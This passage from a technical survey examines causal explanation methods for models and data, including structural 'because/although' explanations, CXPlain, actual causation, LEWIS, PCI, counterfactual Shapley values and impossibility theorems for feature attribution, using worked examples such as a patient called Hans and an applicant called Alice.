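The word is "because" if the product is positive and "although" if it is negative. In a linear model, $\alpha_{X\to Y}(x-\phi_X)$ is how much the cause moved the effect from the value it would have had with the cause at its reference value. So "because" means that the cause pushed the effect in the direction in which the effect differs from its own reference value.

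The table gives all eight combinations. Its last column shows how a proof in the 2022 version of the original paper classifies them.

| Sign of arrow | Cause | Effect | Product | 2025 rules | 2022 proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + | High | High | + | Because | Because |
| + | Low | Low | + | Because | Because |
| + | High | Low | − | Although | **Because** |
| + | Low | High | − | Although | Although |
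| − | High | Low | + | Because | **Although** |
| − | Low | High | + | Because | Because |
| − | High | High | − | Although | **Because** |
| − | Low | Low | − | Although | **Because** |

The two versions differ in four of the eight cases, two of which occur in Hans's example. Under the 2022 classification, Hans's health would be bad because his nutrition is good, although he is old. Zečević and colleagues report the sensible result for Hans, so they evidently did not apply the rules as printed. The proof's conclusion that no arrow can trigger both rules still holds, because each combination gets only one word.

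The retitled version contains a possible source of the mistake. It gives the arrow from age to health a plus and the arrow from nutrition to health a minus, the reverse of what the example requires. With those signs, the faulty classification produces the right words for Hans. Dhami and Kersting describe their new rules as an adaptation to data over time, but the rules also correct this error, so they are the better choice for implementing the method.

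#### A sign from the wrong comparison

Even correct rules can produce a wrong explanation if the signs in the graph are wrong. Zečević and colleagues apply their method to a well-known kidney stone dataset, in which 78% of patients recovered after open surgery and 83% after percutaneous nephrolithotomy. Open surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The overall comparison is misleading because stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the chance of recovery.

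Suppose a patient with a large stone had the second procedure and did not recover. The paper's explanation is that the patient did not recover because of the large stone, *although* they had the procedure. But this procedure lowers the chance of recovery compared with open surgery, so the arrow should have a minus. Since the patient had the procedure and did not recover, the product is then positive and the correct word is "because". "Although" would make sense if the alternative were no treatment, but everyone in this comparison received one of the two treatments.

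If the graph in the same example leaves out the size of the stone, the explanation becomes "the patient did not recover although they had the procedure", which gives no reason. Zečević and colleagues suggest adding "because of an unknown reason" when a cause is missing.

### What "mostly" measures

The word "mostly" seems right for Hans, and the equations behind the data support it. Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Interventional Sum-Product Networks*, created the data set by simulating 100,000 people. *χSPN* (2024) gives these equations for it:

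$$N = \tfrac12 A + U_N,\qquad H = \tfrac{1}{100}(100-A^2) + \tfrac12 N + U_H,\qquad M = \tfrac12 H + U_M$$

Ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the noise terms average 10, 40 and 20. Compared with the average person, Hans's age lowers his health by about 55 points and his nutrition raises it by about 12. His health is only about 23 points below average, so unrecorded influences must have raised it by about 20. These figures are approximate because the equations give an average mobility of about 33, not the 35.6 in Hans's example. Age is clearly the main reason for his poor health. But the unrecorded influences raised his health more than his nutrition did, and the sentence omits them because they are not in the graph.

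The rule does not make this calculation, however. It compares only the coefficients, and their sizes depend on the units of measurement. In the simulated data for the 2025 version, this year's health is roughly

$$H_t = 0.6\,H_{t-1} - 0.08\,A_t + 0.24\,N_t$$

If these coefficients are the strengths in the graph, the rules attach "mostly" to last year's health. If the same data recorded age in decades, age's coefficient would be −0.8 and the rules would attach "mostly" to age instead, even though the patients' health would be the same.

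The rule also doesn't account for how unusual a person's values are. Suppose each year of age lowers health by 0.5 points and each point of nutrition raises it by 0.4. A patient is one year older than average, and their nutrition is 30 points below average. Age has lowered this patient's health by 0.5 points and nutrition has lowered it by 12, but the rule would produce the explanation that their health is bad mostly because of their age.

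Comparing the sizes of $\alpha_{X\to Y}(x-\mu_X)$ would solve both problems, because the units of X cancel out and a value close to average makes the product small. In a linear model of health, these products are the marginal Shapley values of the direct causes of health. The rule could therefore take its sizes from an attribution method and still use the graph for the wording.

Two smaller problems would remain. The largest of three contributions may be less than half of the total, as with 4, 3 and 3, and "mostly" then overstates it. The wording scheme also allows "mostly" before "although". In the 2025 data, nutrition has a larger coefficient than age, so a graph with only these two causes would produce the explanation that Hans's health is bad "because of his high age, mostly although his nutrition is good". Allowing "mostly" only with "because" would prevent this.

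### The comparison with CXPlain

For Hans, CXPlain ranked age first and health last, without showing the route or the direction of any effect. These omissions follow from how the method works. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, start with a trained model and a set of cases whose true outcomes are known. For each case they hide one feature at a time, for example by replacing it with zero or with its average, and measure how much the model's error grows:

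$$\Delta\varepsilon_i = \text{error without feature } i - \text{error with all features}$$

They divide each increase by the sum of all the increases, so the scores add up to 1. They then train a second model to predict these scores from the features alone, so it can explain new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. Training several such models on random resamples of the data gives a range for each score, and a wide range indicates that the score is uncertain.

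The earlier model that uses only health predicts a mobility of 27.6 for Hans, whose actual mobility is 26.2. If average health brings the output to 35.6, hiding Hans's health increases the squared error from 2.0 to 88.4. Hiding his age changes nothing, so health scores 1 and age scores 0. A healthy patient with a predicted mobility of 43.6 and an actual mobility of 45.0 has the same errors and therefore the same scores, although health lowered the output for Hans and raised it for this patient.

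A negative $\Delta\varepsilon_i$ would mean that the feature made this prediction less accurate, but it still would not show whether the feature raised or lowered the output.

Schwab and Karlen call the scores causal under the economist Clive Granger's definition, in which one variable causes another if it improves predictions of it. The definition assumes that the data include every relevant variable and that causes come before their effects. Both assumptions are doubtful for most data about the world, but they hold for a trained model, whose output depends only on its inputs. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) likewise describes a CXPlain score as the causal influence of adding a feature to the model's inputs. CXPlain therefore fits the first view, which treats the model as the whole causal system.

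#### Whether the two methods explained the same thing

A structural causal explanation of Hans's mobility is about the recorded outcome and involves no predictive model. CXPlain's scores measure how much each feature helps a model predict that outcome, so the two methods can give different answers and both be right.

Zečević and colleagues gave CXPlain the true causal model and trained ten explanation networks. In that model, mobility depends only on health and noise. A predictor of the same form would ignore age and nutrition, so health would score 1 and the others 0. But CXPlain scored health lowest. Either CXPlain was explaining a function that also used age and nutrition, or its estimates were poor.

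The value used to hide a feature could also have affected the result. Replacing Hans's health with zero changes it by only 2.6, whereas replacing his age with zero changes it by 93.8. If the predictor used all three features, this difference alone could make health look unimportant. Schwab and Karlen recommend zero only when it has no special meaning. Zečević and colleagues write only that they chose suitable settings, so this remains possible.

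They also object that CXPlain gives the same scores to any two patients with identical records, even if unrecorded causes differ between them. A structural causal explanation has the same limitation, since the program calculates it from the record, the averages and the graph. The comparison also does not show that the sizes of CXPlain's scores were wrong, because the researchers did not compare them with the correct scores for a known predictor.

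### Explaining a model's output

The rules can also explain a prediction, but the graph needs a new variable for the model's output. Every input the model uses should have an arrow to this variable, with a sign and strength taken from experiments on the model. The why-question compares the output with the average output. The arrows between real features can stay, so the explanation continues from the model's inputs to their causes in the world.

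These additions matter most when a model relies on an effect of the outcome, as when it predicts lung cancer from chest pain. In the graph of the disease, the arrow runs from cancer to pain. Another arrow must run from pain to the model's output, or the explanation would leave out the reason for the prediction.

The model for the 90-year-old patient was 30 + 0.4 × health − 0.1 × age, and its output was 23, compared with an average of 34. The new variable has a positive arrow from health and a negative one from age. The patient's health is low and their age is high, so the rules produce the sentence "The predicted mobility is low, mostly because health is bad, and because age is high."

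This sentence leaves out that age also lowers health, which accounts for 6 of the 9 points by which age lowers the output. The program drops the arrow from age to health because both variables already appear as causes of the output, just as it dropped the arrow from age to nutrition for Hans. This convention avoids repetition, but it hides the indirect effect of any feature that also acts directly. Dhami and Kersting's version shows these indirect effects by giving each explained variable its own sentence, so here it would add that health is bad because age is high.

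### Explanations over time

Hans's mobility this year depends partly on his mobility last year, which a graph of a single moment cannot show. Dhami and Kersting therefore label each variable with a time and let arrows connect variables at different times. The rules stay the same, except that the program compares each value with the reference for the same time.

Long histories would make nested sentences unreadable, so the program first builds an *explanation tree*. The root is the value being explained, and its direct causes branch off it, each marked with its time and the result of the rules. The program then adds the causes of those causes, down to a chosen depth, explaining each variable at most once for any given time. A user can limit the tree to the strongest few causes or to those above a minimum strength. Both limits use the raw coefficients, so a change of units could remove a cause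 from the explanation.

The program then merges the repeated sentences for variables whose explanation stays the same from year to year. In one example, Hans's mobility has been below average for three years, mostly because it was low the year before, but also because his health was poor. His nutrition was above average in all three years, but the reasons changed. In the first year, it was good because of his age, despite bad nutrition the year before. In the next two years, the reasons were his age and his good nutrition the year before. This change comes from random noise in the data, not from a change in the causal relations.

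The example simulates 10,000 patients, aged 30 to 80 at the start, over 50 yearly steps. Each year, 60% of a patient's nutrition, health and mobility carries over from the previous year, and the other 40% comes from a new value that depends on the variable's other causes. The new value is 0.5 × age for nutrition, −0.2 × age + 0.6 × nutrition for health, and 0.5 × health for mobility, each with a little noise.

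In these data, being older improves health in the long run. Each extra year of age directly lowers the new value of health by 0.2, but it eventually raises nutrition by 0.5, which raises health by 0.3. The program gives high age as a reason for Hans's bad health, which is correct for the direct effect, and adds in the next sentence that age improved his nutrition. A reader would have to combine the two effects, with their sizes, to find that the overall effect is positive.

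#### Explaining the actions of a game agent

The tree can also run forwards, from an event to its effects. These *anticipative* explanations list each effect and whether it is positive or negative, while *retrospective* ones give an event's causes. Dhami and Kersting use both to explain the behaviour of a computer-controlled player in a simple game called CoinRunner. The player starts with 20 points and loses one every second until it reaches a goal. Each coin is worth 5 points. Running into an enemy is worth 9 points if the player has picked up a power-up, but otherwise ends the game with a score of −20.

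One kind of player, the "Killer", collects the power-up, attacks the enemy and then goes to the goal. Its behaviour depends on what is left on the board, so the researchers used separate causal graphs for three situations: both the power-up and the enemy are present, only the enemy is present, or neither is. They used three statistical methods to learn the graphs from 500 recorded games, in which the Killer occasionally deviated from its usual behaviour. Most variables here are yes-or-no facts, so the program doesn't compare them with an average. It uses "because" if the arrow is positive and the two facts have the same value, or if the arrow is negative and the values differ.

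The researchers programmed the Killer, so they know that it attacks once the power-up is gone and the enemy is still there. Two of the three methods produced explanations for why it was targeting the enemy that included the fact that it already had the power-up. The third method's explanation included the enemy's presence but not the power-up. Two of the three explanations used the word "mostly" for the fact that the Killer had already been targeting the enemy a moment earlier. That fact predicts well what the Killer will do next, but it doesn't explain why the Killer began targeting the enemy.

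The anticipative explanations are harder to interpret because the graphs cover only one time step. According to two of the methods, targeting the enemy has a negative effect on killing it in the next step. Killing takes several steps because the player must first approach and collide with the enemy, so an effect one step ahead can have the opposite sign from the final result. The listed effects also do not show that the player was pursuing them. The Killer follows a fixed rule, and the explanation would list the same consequences whether or not they influenced its choice.

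#### A comparison on 100 patients

Dhami and Kersting compared their method with LEWIS, which scores features using counterfactuals, and with causal Shapley values. They recorded only whether each value in the simulated patient data was above or below average, and included each variable's value from the year before. They then trained a separate prediction model for each of the other two methods and explained the predictions for 100 patients with low predicted mobility.

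| | LEWIS | Causal Shapley values | Structural explanation over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it explained | A trained model's output | A trained model's output | The outcome in the data |
| Typical result | Often near 0 for every feature | Largest for last year's mobility | Last year's mobility and this year's health |
| Direct causes marked | No | Not in the scores plotted | Yes |
| Direction of an effect | By trial and error | By comparing low- and high-mobility patients | In the wording |

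The structural explanation gave mobility's two direct causes as reasons. The causal Shapley values were larger for last year's health than for this year's, which Dhami and Kersting attribute to the many indirect effects. This ranking may well be correct for total effects. In the equations, one extra point of health this year raises this year's mobility by 0.2. One extra point last year raises it by 0.12 through this year's health and by another 0.12 through last year's mobility, for a total of 0.24.

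The researchers call the comparison very asymmetric because the methods have different purposes. It also doesn't measure accuracy, so it shows only which kinds of information each method reports. The plotted scores combined direct and indirect effects, although causal Shapley values can report the two separately. A fairer test would have plotted them separately and used all three methods to explain the same model.

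### The limit to linear effects

The rules need one sign and one strength for each arrow. A linear model provides both, but no single number can describe an effect that depends on the cause's current value. Dhami and Kersting acknowledge that their version also has this limit.

The relationships in Hans's data are not linear. In the *χSPN* equations, the direct effect of one more year of age on health is −A/50, which is −0.4 at age 20 and about −1.9 at Hans's age. The sign is always negative, so "because" and "although" are still correct. But one more point of nutrition always adds 0.5 to health, so the larger coefficient switches from nutrition to age at 25. A single graph would use "mostly" for the same cause whatever the person's age.

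An effect that changes direction is a worse problem. In the earlier exercise example, health was 10 + 4x − 0.25x² for someone who exercises x hours a week. Suppose the reference is 4 hours, where more exercise still improves health, so the arrow gets a plus. Health is 22 at the reference but only 10 for someone who exercises for 16 hours. Under the rules, the explanation would be that this person's health is bad *although* they exercise a lot, when the exercise made it bad. Calculating the sign from the actual change, from 4 hours to 16, would give the right word. This requires the equation for health as well as the graph, and if causes interact, the sign also depends on the values of the other causes.

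Zečević and colleagues prove that their method can use the output of any algorithm that learns a causal graph, because it needs only a number for each arrow. The method will therefore always produce a sentence, but the sentence may be false. Some algorithms output only 1 for an arrow and 0 for no arrow. Every effect then counts as positive, and the explanation would be that Hans's health is bad "although he is old". The researchers also tried a linear learning method on Hans's data. It did output signs, but one was wrong, so the explanation was that Hans's health was poor because of his good nutrition.

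Separate graphs for different situations, as in the game, can handle some non-linear effects. In Dhami and Kersting's example, age worsens nutrition until 25, perhaps because of alcohol and junk food, and improves it afterwards. The program could use one graph for younger people and another for older people. This works if the effect keeps the same sign within each group and the analyst knows in advance where to divide the groups.

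## Explaining a single prediction by what made the difference

A signed arrow describes a cause's general effect, but people who receive a decision usually want to know what mattered in their own case. In the earlier example, the treatment's average effect was zero because it helped men and harmed women equally, yet it may have been the whole reason one particular man recovered. A feature with a large average effect can also play no part in a given decision. On the fourth view, the causes of an output are the facts that this output depended on, whatever their effects in other cases.

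*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* illustrates this with an invented bank that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice and Bob, who both have bad credit. Bob's credit explains his rejection, but Alice's gender explains hers, because the bank never checked her credit.

### Actual causes

Lawyers often test for a cause by asking whether the result would have happened "but for" the suspected cause. This works for Bob, who would have got the loan with good credit. It fails for Alice because she would still have been refused as a man with bad credit or as a woman with good credit, so neither her sex nor her credit counts as a cause.

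Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, solve this problem by fixing some of the other facts while changing the suspected cause. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use a later and simpler version of the definition. A fact X = x is an *actual cause* of a result if it meets three conditions:

- X = x and the result both occurred.
- There are other variables W such that, with W held at their actual values, changing X would have prevented the result.
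- X = x contains nothing superfluous. If a smaller part of it meets the second condition, only that part is a cause.

Alice did not fail a credit check, because she never had one. That fact can be held fixed:

| Change | Held fixed | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman → man | Nothing | Rejected |
| Woman → man | No failed check | Approved |
| Bad credit → good credit | Any other facts | Rejected |

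Her gender, not her credit, is therefore an actual cause of the rejection. The second row describes an odd applicant, a man with bad credit who has not failed his check, but it isolates the route by which Alice's gender affected the decision. The same method can separate the routes of an indirect effect. In an example from Halpern and Pass, gender affects a loan decision through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. Holding perceived reliability at its actual value leaves only the effect through salary.

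Suppose a second bank has no separate credit check, and its software rejects anyone who is a woman or has bad credit. Alice's gender and her bad credit would each be enough for a rejection, and there is no intermediate step to hold fixed. She would get the loan only if both were changed. Under the later definition, the two facts together are one cause, and neither is a cause by itself.

Under the 2008 definition, each of them is a cause. Halpern and Pearl's example is a forest fire started by two arsonists, when either match alone would have burned down the forest. Their definition lets us suppose, within limits, that other variables had different values. If we suppose that the second arsonist dropped no match, the first arsonist's match makes the difference.

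Both banks lend only to men with good credit, so they make the same decision about every possible applicant. But Alice's credit is part of the cause at the second bank and not at the first. Actual causation depends on the steps that led to a decision, so a model's inputs and outputs are not always enough to determine it.

### What the asker does not yet know

Halpern and Pearl distinguish a cause from an explanation, which also depends on what the asker knows. If someone already knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos for years, this fact doesn't explain his lung cancer to them, but the link between asbestos and cancer might. Consider all the situations that the asker thinks possible. A fact is an explanation if:

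- the event to be explained happened in all of these situations;
- the fact is enough to cause the event in every situation where the fact is true;
- no part of the fact would do as well alone;
- the asker does not yet know whether the fact is true.

Suppose a journalist knows the first bank's rules and knows that it rejected an applicant. The applicant could be a woman with good credit, a woman with bad credit or a man with bad credit. "The applicant is a woman" is an explanation, because gender is a cause of the rejection in both cases where the applicant is a woman. "The applicant has bad credit" is not an explanation, because bad credit does not cause the rejection if the applicant is a woman.

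It is still a *partial explanation*. Halpern and Pearl measure its *goodness* by the probability that the fact explains the event, given that the fact is true. If the three kinds of applicant are equally common, the goodness of bad credit is 1/2.

Alice already knows that she is a woman, but she doesn't know the bank's rule. The general form of the definition allows part of the causal model to be the explanation, so the rule can explain the rejection to her. Someone who already knows both her gender and the rule has nothing further to learn that would explain it.

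### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Actual causation gives a yes or no, and testing for it requires the equations of the system. Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency come in degrees, and past data can sometimes supply them. LEWIS, the system of Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, applies them to classifiers. Let x be a more favourable value of a feature and x′ a less favourable one, and let Ŷ be 1 for approval and 0 for rejection:

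$$\text{necessity} = P(\hat Y_{x'} = 0 \mid X = x,\ \hat Y = 1)\qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(\hat Y_{x} = 1 \mid X = x',\ \hat Y = 0)$$

The necessity score of a feature is the probability that the model would have rejected an approved applicant if the feature had had a worse value. The sufficiency score is the probability that it would have approved a rejected applicant if the feature had had a better value. Maeve was rejected, and the sufficiency score for the purpose of her loan is 28%, so she would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. Irrfan was approved, and the necessity score for his credit history is 53%, so he would have had a 53% chance of rejection with a worse credit history.

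These are probabilities of events that did not happen, so data alone do not determine them. LEWIS requires a causal graph and two assumptions. Some set of recorded variables C must account for everything that affects both the feature and the model's other inputs. The model must also be *monotone*, which means that a better value never turns an approval into a rejection. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\sum_c P(\hat Y=1\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x') - P(\hat Y=1\mid x')}{P(\hat Y=0\mid x')}$$

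The sum is the approval rate that people with the worse value would have had with the better one. An invented lender's records show how this works. Half the applicants have low savings and half have high savings, and age affects both savings and the decision:

| Age group | Share of low savers | Share of high savers | Approved with low savings | Approved with high savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
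| Under 40 | 75% | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 40 and over | 25% | 75% | 60% | 80% |

The lender approves 30% of low savers. If their savings had been high and their ages the same, it would have approved 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 80% = 57.5% of them. The extra 27.5 points come from the 70% it rejected, so the sufficiency of high savings is 27.5/70, or about 39%. The lender approves 72.5% of high savers and would have approved 50% of them if their savings had been low, so the necessity of high savings is 22.5/72.5, or about 31%. Ignoring age would give a sufficiency of 61%, because high savers are mostly older.

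This result depends heavily on the monotonicity assumption. Without it, high savings might have caused some approved low savers to be rejected, in which case more of the rejected applicants must have gained approval. Galhotra and colleagues' bounds then put the sufficiency anywhere between 39% and 82%.

LEWIS can also score a feature that the model does not use. Galhotra and colleagues mention an online shop that set its prices by customers' distance from competitors' stores. Income was not an input, but people with low incomes tended to live further from those stores and so paid more. The scores include this indirect influence without separating it from direct influence.

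### Direction as a contrast between two values

None of these scores has a sign. A sufficiency of 39% is a probability, and the direction of the effect comes from the two values it compares, here low and high savings. The purpose of a loan has no "higher" or "lower" values, so the direction can only be stated as a contrast, such as "furniture rather than a car".

The same feature value can count both for and against a person. Suppose the model rejects an applicant with medium savings. LEWIS measures the *negative contribution* of medium savings as the chance that higher savings would have led to approval. It measures the *positive contribution* as the chance that similar applicants whom the model rejected with lower savings would have been approved with medium savings. If these chances are 39% and 20%, medium savings hurt the applicant compared with high savings and helped compared with low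 savings. A single signed score could show only one of these comparisons or a combination of both.

For its main scores, LEWIS reports the maximum over all pairs of a feature's values, so a score alone does not show which change in value it refers to. That may be why Dhami and Kersting could find directions in LEWIS's scores for the Hans data only by trial and error.

### Degrees of actual causation

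Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency can be misleading in cases like Alice's. In a second version of the example, the first bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It still approves 5% of the men who fail the check, and it rejects 10% of the women who pass. If Alice were a man, she would have a 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% chance of a loan. With good credit, she would have a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance. Her credit therefore gets four times the necessity score of her gender, although the bank probably never checked her credit.

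This example comes from *probabilistic causal impact* (PCI), a framework that combines such probabilities with Halpern and Pearl's method of holding facts fixed. A computer randomly draws the chance events, a set of suspected causes and a set of facts to hold fixed. It then runs the model twice, first with the suspected causes at their actual values and then with them at alternative values. A feature's score depends on how often the result occurs in the first run but not in the second.

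Alice's gender shows how the calculation works. With a probability of 70%, the bank would check her as a man but not as a woman. The second run then has four equally likely versions:

| What changes | Held fixed | Chance of approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | Nothing | 5% |
| Gender | No failed check | 100% |
| Gender and credit | Nothing | 100% |
| Gender and credit | No failed check | 100% |

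The average in this case is 76%. It is 29% if the bank would check her in both cases (a probability of 20%) and 0 if it would check her in neither (10%), so the overall average is 59%. The same calculation for credit gives 45%. The published scores, 0.263 for gender and 0.199 for credit, are these averages multiplied by a constant that reflects how often each feature is among the chosen suspects. If no facts are held fixed, credit again scores higher, with 0.240 against 0.210 for gender.

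The researchers intend credit to have a positive score, since the bank might have checked Alice. But nearly four fifths of that score comes from the 70% case, in runs where her gender changed too. The score therefore depends heavily on which combinations the analyst allows, and they recommend testing this.

In the paper's chain example, the first variable and the mediator each have a causal Shapley value of 0.25, but their PCI scores are 0.186 and 0.319. The researchers say that PCI separates direct from indirect causes, but acknowledge that giving the direct cause the higher score is only a convention. A reader would still need the graph to know which cause was direct, whereas the two parts of a causal Shapley value show this explicitly.

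In other experiments, PCI gave the same results as actual causation on all ten checks in a synthetic model. With an hour of computing time, an exact search for actual causes could handle about 17 variables. PCI could handle between 73 and 145, depending on its settings, and was right in more than 85% of cases up to about 60 variables. In a simulated epidemic with both a lockdown and masks, the but-for test could not distinguish between the two policies. PCI gave the lockdown about twice as much responsibility as masks for the size of the peak, and ranked it first in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics.

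The researchers also ran PCI on a house-valuation model in commercial use. PCI spread responsibility across the model's internal variables, while SHAP concentrated it on a few near the output. Nobody knows the correct division of responsibility for this model, so the test shows only that PCI can feasibly be calculated for it.

### A summary of an event's causal history

The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Lee and colleagues turn this idea into a score. They point out that the effects of single variables can miss part of the history. If it rained while a sprinkler was on, changing either fact alone leaves the grass wet. They therefore change whole groups of variables. The *natural total effect* of a group Z on an individual's outcome is

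$$\mathrm{NTE}(Z) = Y(u) - E_{u'}\big[Y_{Z(u')}(u)\big]$$

where u stands for the individual's own unobserved circumstances and u′ for those of someone drawn at random. In words, it is the actual outcome minus the average outcome this individual would have had with other people's values of Z. Since u is unknown, the method averages over all circumstances that fit what is known about the individual. Using random people as the baseline also gives unusual causes more weight. Oxygen is necessary for a forest fire, but almost any random replacement for "oxygen present" is also "oxygen present", so its effect is close to zero.

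The *generalized direct effect* of a variable X is what it adds to a group:

$$\mathrm{GDE}_Z(X) = \mathrm{NTE}(Z\cup\{X\}) - \mathrm{NTE}(Z)$$

Averaging this over all orders in which the variables can join the group gives X's *counterfactual Shapley value*.

Suppose half the applicants to the second bank are women, half have bad credit, and the two are independent. We count a rejection as 1 and a loan as 0. If we replace only Alice's gender or only her credit, she is still rejected, so both effects are 0. If we replace both, she gets the loan a quarter of the time, so their joint effect is 0.25 and each feature's score is 0.125. The method therefore finds both sufficient causes, which the but-for test missed.

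If only gender and credit are listed as variables, the scores are the same for the first bank, where the credit check never took place. Adding "failed a check" changes them to 0.167 for gender and 0.042 each for credit and the check. The scores can therefore reflect that the bank stopped before looking at Alice's credit, but only if the user lists the step that shows this.

A generalized direct effect is not a direct effect in Pearl's sense, because X can still affect variables outside the group. For the 90-year-old patient, age's generalized direct effect equals its true direct effect only if health is already in the group. The final scores are the same as the causal Shapley values. The framework gives credit to both direct and indirect causes but does not label which is which.

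Counterfactual Shapley values fit the individual case more closely than Shapley values based on interventions. Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on coloured digits in which every zero was white, so changing the hue of a zero could not affect the output. The values based on interventions still gave hue some credit for zeros, because they average over other digits. The counterfactual values are harder to calculate from data, so the researchers could give only a range for each, but hue's ranges for zeros all included 0. They note that the method needs further work before it can handle many variables.

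### Explaining images through concepts

LEWIS works when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as savings, but an explanation in terms of single pixels is of little use. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the probability of sufficiency for concepts such as "grey hair". It combines the classifier with a causal model of the concepts and a program that redraws a photograph to match a changed concept.

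They explained a classifier that judges whether a celebrity in a photograph is young. Among people it judged young, giving them grey hair was sufficient to change the verdict to "old" in 31.8% of cases, and adding glasses was sufficient in 0.2%. Grey hair changed the verdict for 58.0% of men and 18.1% of women, which an engineer might want to investigate as a possible bias. Making the person old, including the effects of age on hair and glasses, changed the verdict in 97.2% of cases.

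Indirect effects mattered more for a second classifier, which predicted attractiveness. In the causal model, make-up also affects whether the nose looks pointed and the eyebrows arched. Adding make-up to photographs of young women changed the prediction from unattractive to attractive in 41.0% of cases when these other concepts were allowed to change as a result, and in 35.3% when they were held fixed.

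The result for grey hair is less certain than it appears from the figures, because the program drew grey hair badly and this may have influenced the classifier. Parts of the causal graph are also questionable. A language model helped choose the directions of its arrows, and one arrow runs from gender to smiling. Bjøru and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept.

### Costs and replies

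All of these methods require knowledge of what would have happened to a particular individual, and even a correct causal graph and unlimited data may not provide it. Testing for actual causes and running PCI both require a complete model, while LEWIS needs strong assumptions to give an exact score. An analyst can report a range instead, which works well when the range is narrow. For making people look old, every model that fitted the data gave between 97.0% and 97.3%. The range of 39% to 82% for savings is much less useful. The problem is smaller for questions about a model's own computation, because an analyst can rerun it.

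Computation is also an obstacle, because the number of possible combinations of causes and fixed facts grows exponentially with the number of variables. PCI searches a random sample of these combinations instead of all of them. This saves time when many combinations reveal the same cause, but a sample can easily miss a cause that only one rare combination reveals. The researchers concede that finding that combination may take as long as a full search.

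An event can also have many actual causes, and different people may need different explanations of it. Halpern and Pearl think explanations should depend on who is asking, and suggest ranking them by their probability and their goodness. These criteria can conflict because adding detail to a partial explanation may make it more complete but less likely to be true.

Halpern and Pass respond to a different complaint, that the definition works only for systems described by structural equations. In their general version, a fact A is a cause of B if both are true and there is another true statement C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C still true. A must also contain nothing superfluous. For Alice, C is "she did not fail a credit check". When the statements are simple facts about the variables in a causal model, this version agrees with the existing definition.

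The new version applies wherever there is an account of what would have happened otherwise, so causes can include beliefs and "either-or" facts. It also allows *backtracking*, in which a changed fact implies a different past. For example, backtracking lets one reason that an applicant with a higher salary would probably have had more education, whereas raising the salary in a structural causal model leaves education unchanged.

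This answers the complaint about equations but not the one about knowledge, because someone still has to determine what would have happened if A had been false. The choice of C also needs limits. If C could be any true statement, one could always choose "A is true or B is false", and any two true facts would then pass the test of dependence.

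## Whether the sign of a score shows the direction of an effect

Most attribution scores have a sign, but a positive score does not necessarily mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, even for simple models. In the model for the 90-year-old patient, each extra year of age lowered the output by 0.1 points, and the average age was 60. For a patient aged 40, age therefore has a marginal Shapley value of −0.1 × (40 − 60) = +2.

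In a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient multiplied by the value's distance from the average, so the sign of the score depends on the signs of both. When a value is below average, a feature that lowers the output as it increases gets a positive score, and one that raises the output gets a negative score. The score shows which way this patient's value moved the output from the baseline. To find the direction of the effect, a reader has to divide the score by the value's deviation from the average. Here the patient is 20 years younger than average and their age scores +2, so the effect is +2 / −20 = −0.1 per year. A patient of exactly average age scores 0, although one more year would lower their output as much as anyone else's.

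Division can give the wrong direction when features interact, because a Shapley value averages over situations in which the same feature can have opposite effects. Suppose a model predicts recovery, and one drug adds 3 points when taken alone but subtracts 1 point when taken with a second drug, which has no effect by itself. For a patient who takes both, compared with one who takes neither, the first drug contributes +3 if it is added before the second drug and −1 if it is added after. Its score is the average, +1, yet stopping it would raise this patient's predicted recovery by 1 point. If the two contributions were +1 and −1, the score would be 0.

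### Two models with the same score and opposite slopes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general among methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function and baseline values. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

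The theorem is about how the output responds when one feature moves a limited distance from its present value. It makes two assumptions:

- Some baseline values of the feature lie outside this limited range.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Take any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. A user looks at the scores and applies some rule to decide which of the two the model has. *Specificity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* is the lowest among all models with the second. For every possible rule,

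$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A user who tosses a coin instead of using the scores already gets a sum of 1, so in the worst case the scores cannot improve on guessing.

The proof constructs models that differ near the patient but have the same score. In a small version of this, two invented models predict mobility from weekly exercise alone. The patient exercises for 5 hours and the baseline person for 8. Each model's output follows a straight line between neighbouring rows.

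| Hours of exercise | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 39 | 41 |
| 5 (patient) | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 41 | 39 |
| 8 (baseline) | 39 | 39 |

Completeness requires a score of 40 − 39 = +1 in both models. But an extra hour would raise this patient's predicted mobility in model A and lower it in model B. In general, one can keep any behaviour near the patient and tilt the part of the line farther from the patient until the average baseline output produces any desired score. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, since each other feature can have its own function.

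Narrowing the range around the patient does not help, because the score still depends on what the model does at the baseline. The *gradient*, the slope of the output at the patient's own values, does not depend on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always distinguishes sensitive from insensitive features if the change is small enough.

The theorem as stated does not cover causal Shapley values, because a feature's score can include its effect through other features. But when the features do not affect one another, causal and marginal scores are the same, so the scores still cannot be used to tell the two exercise models apart.

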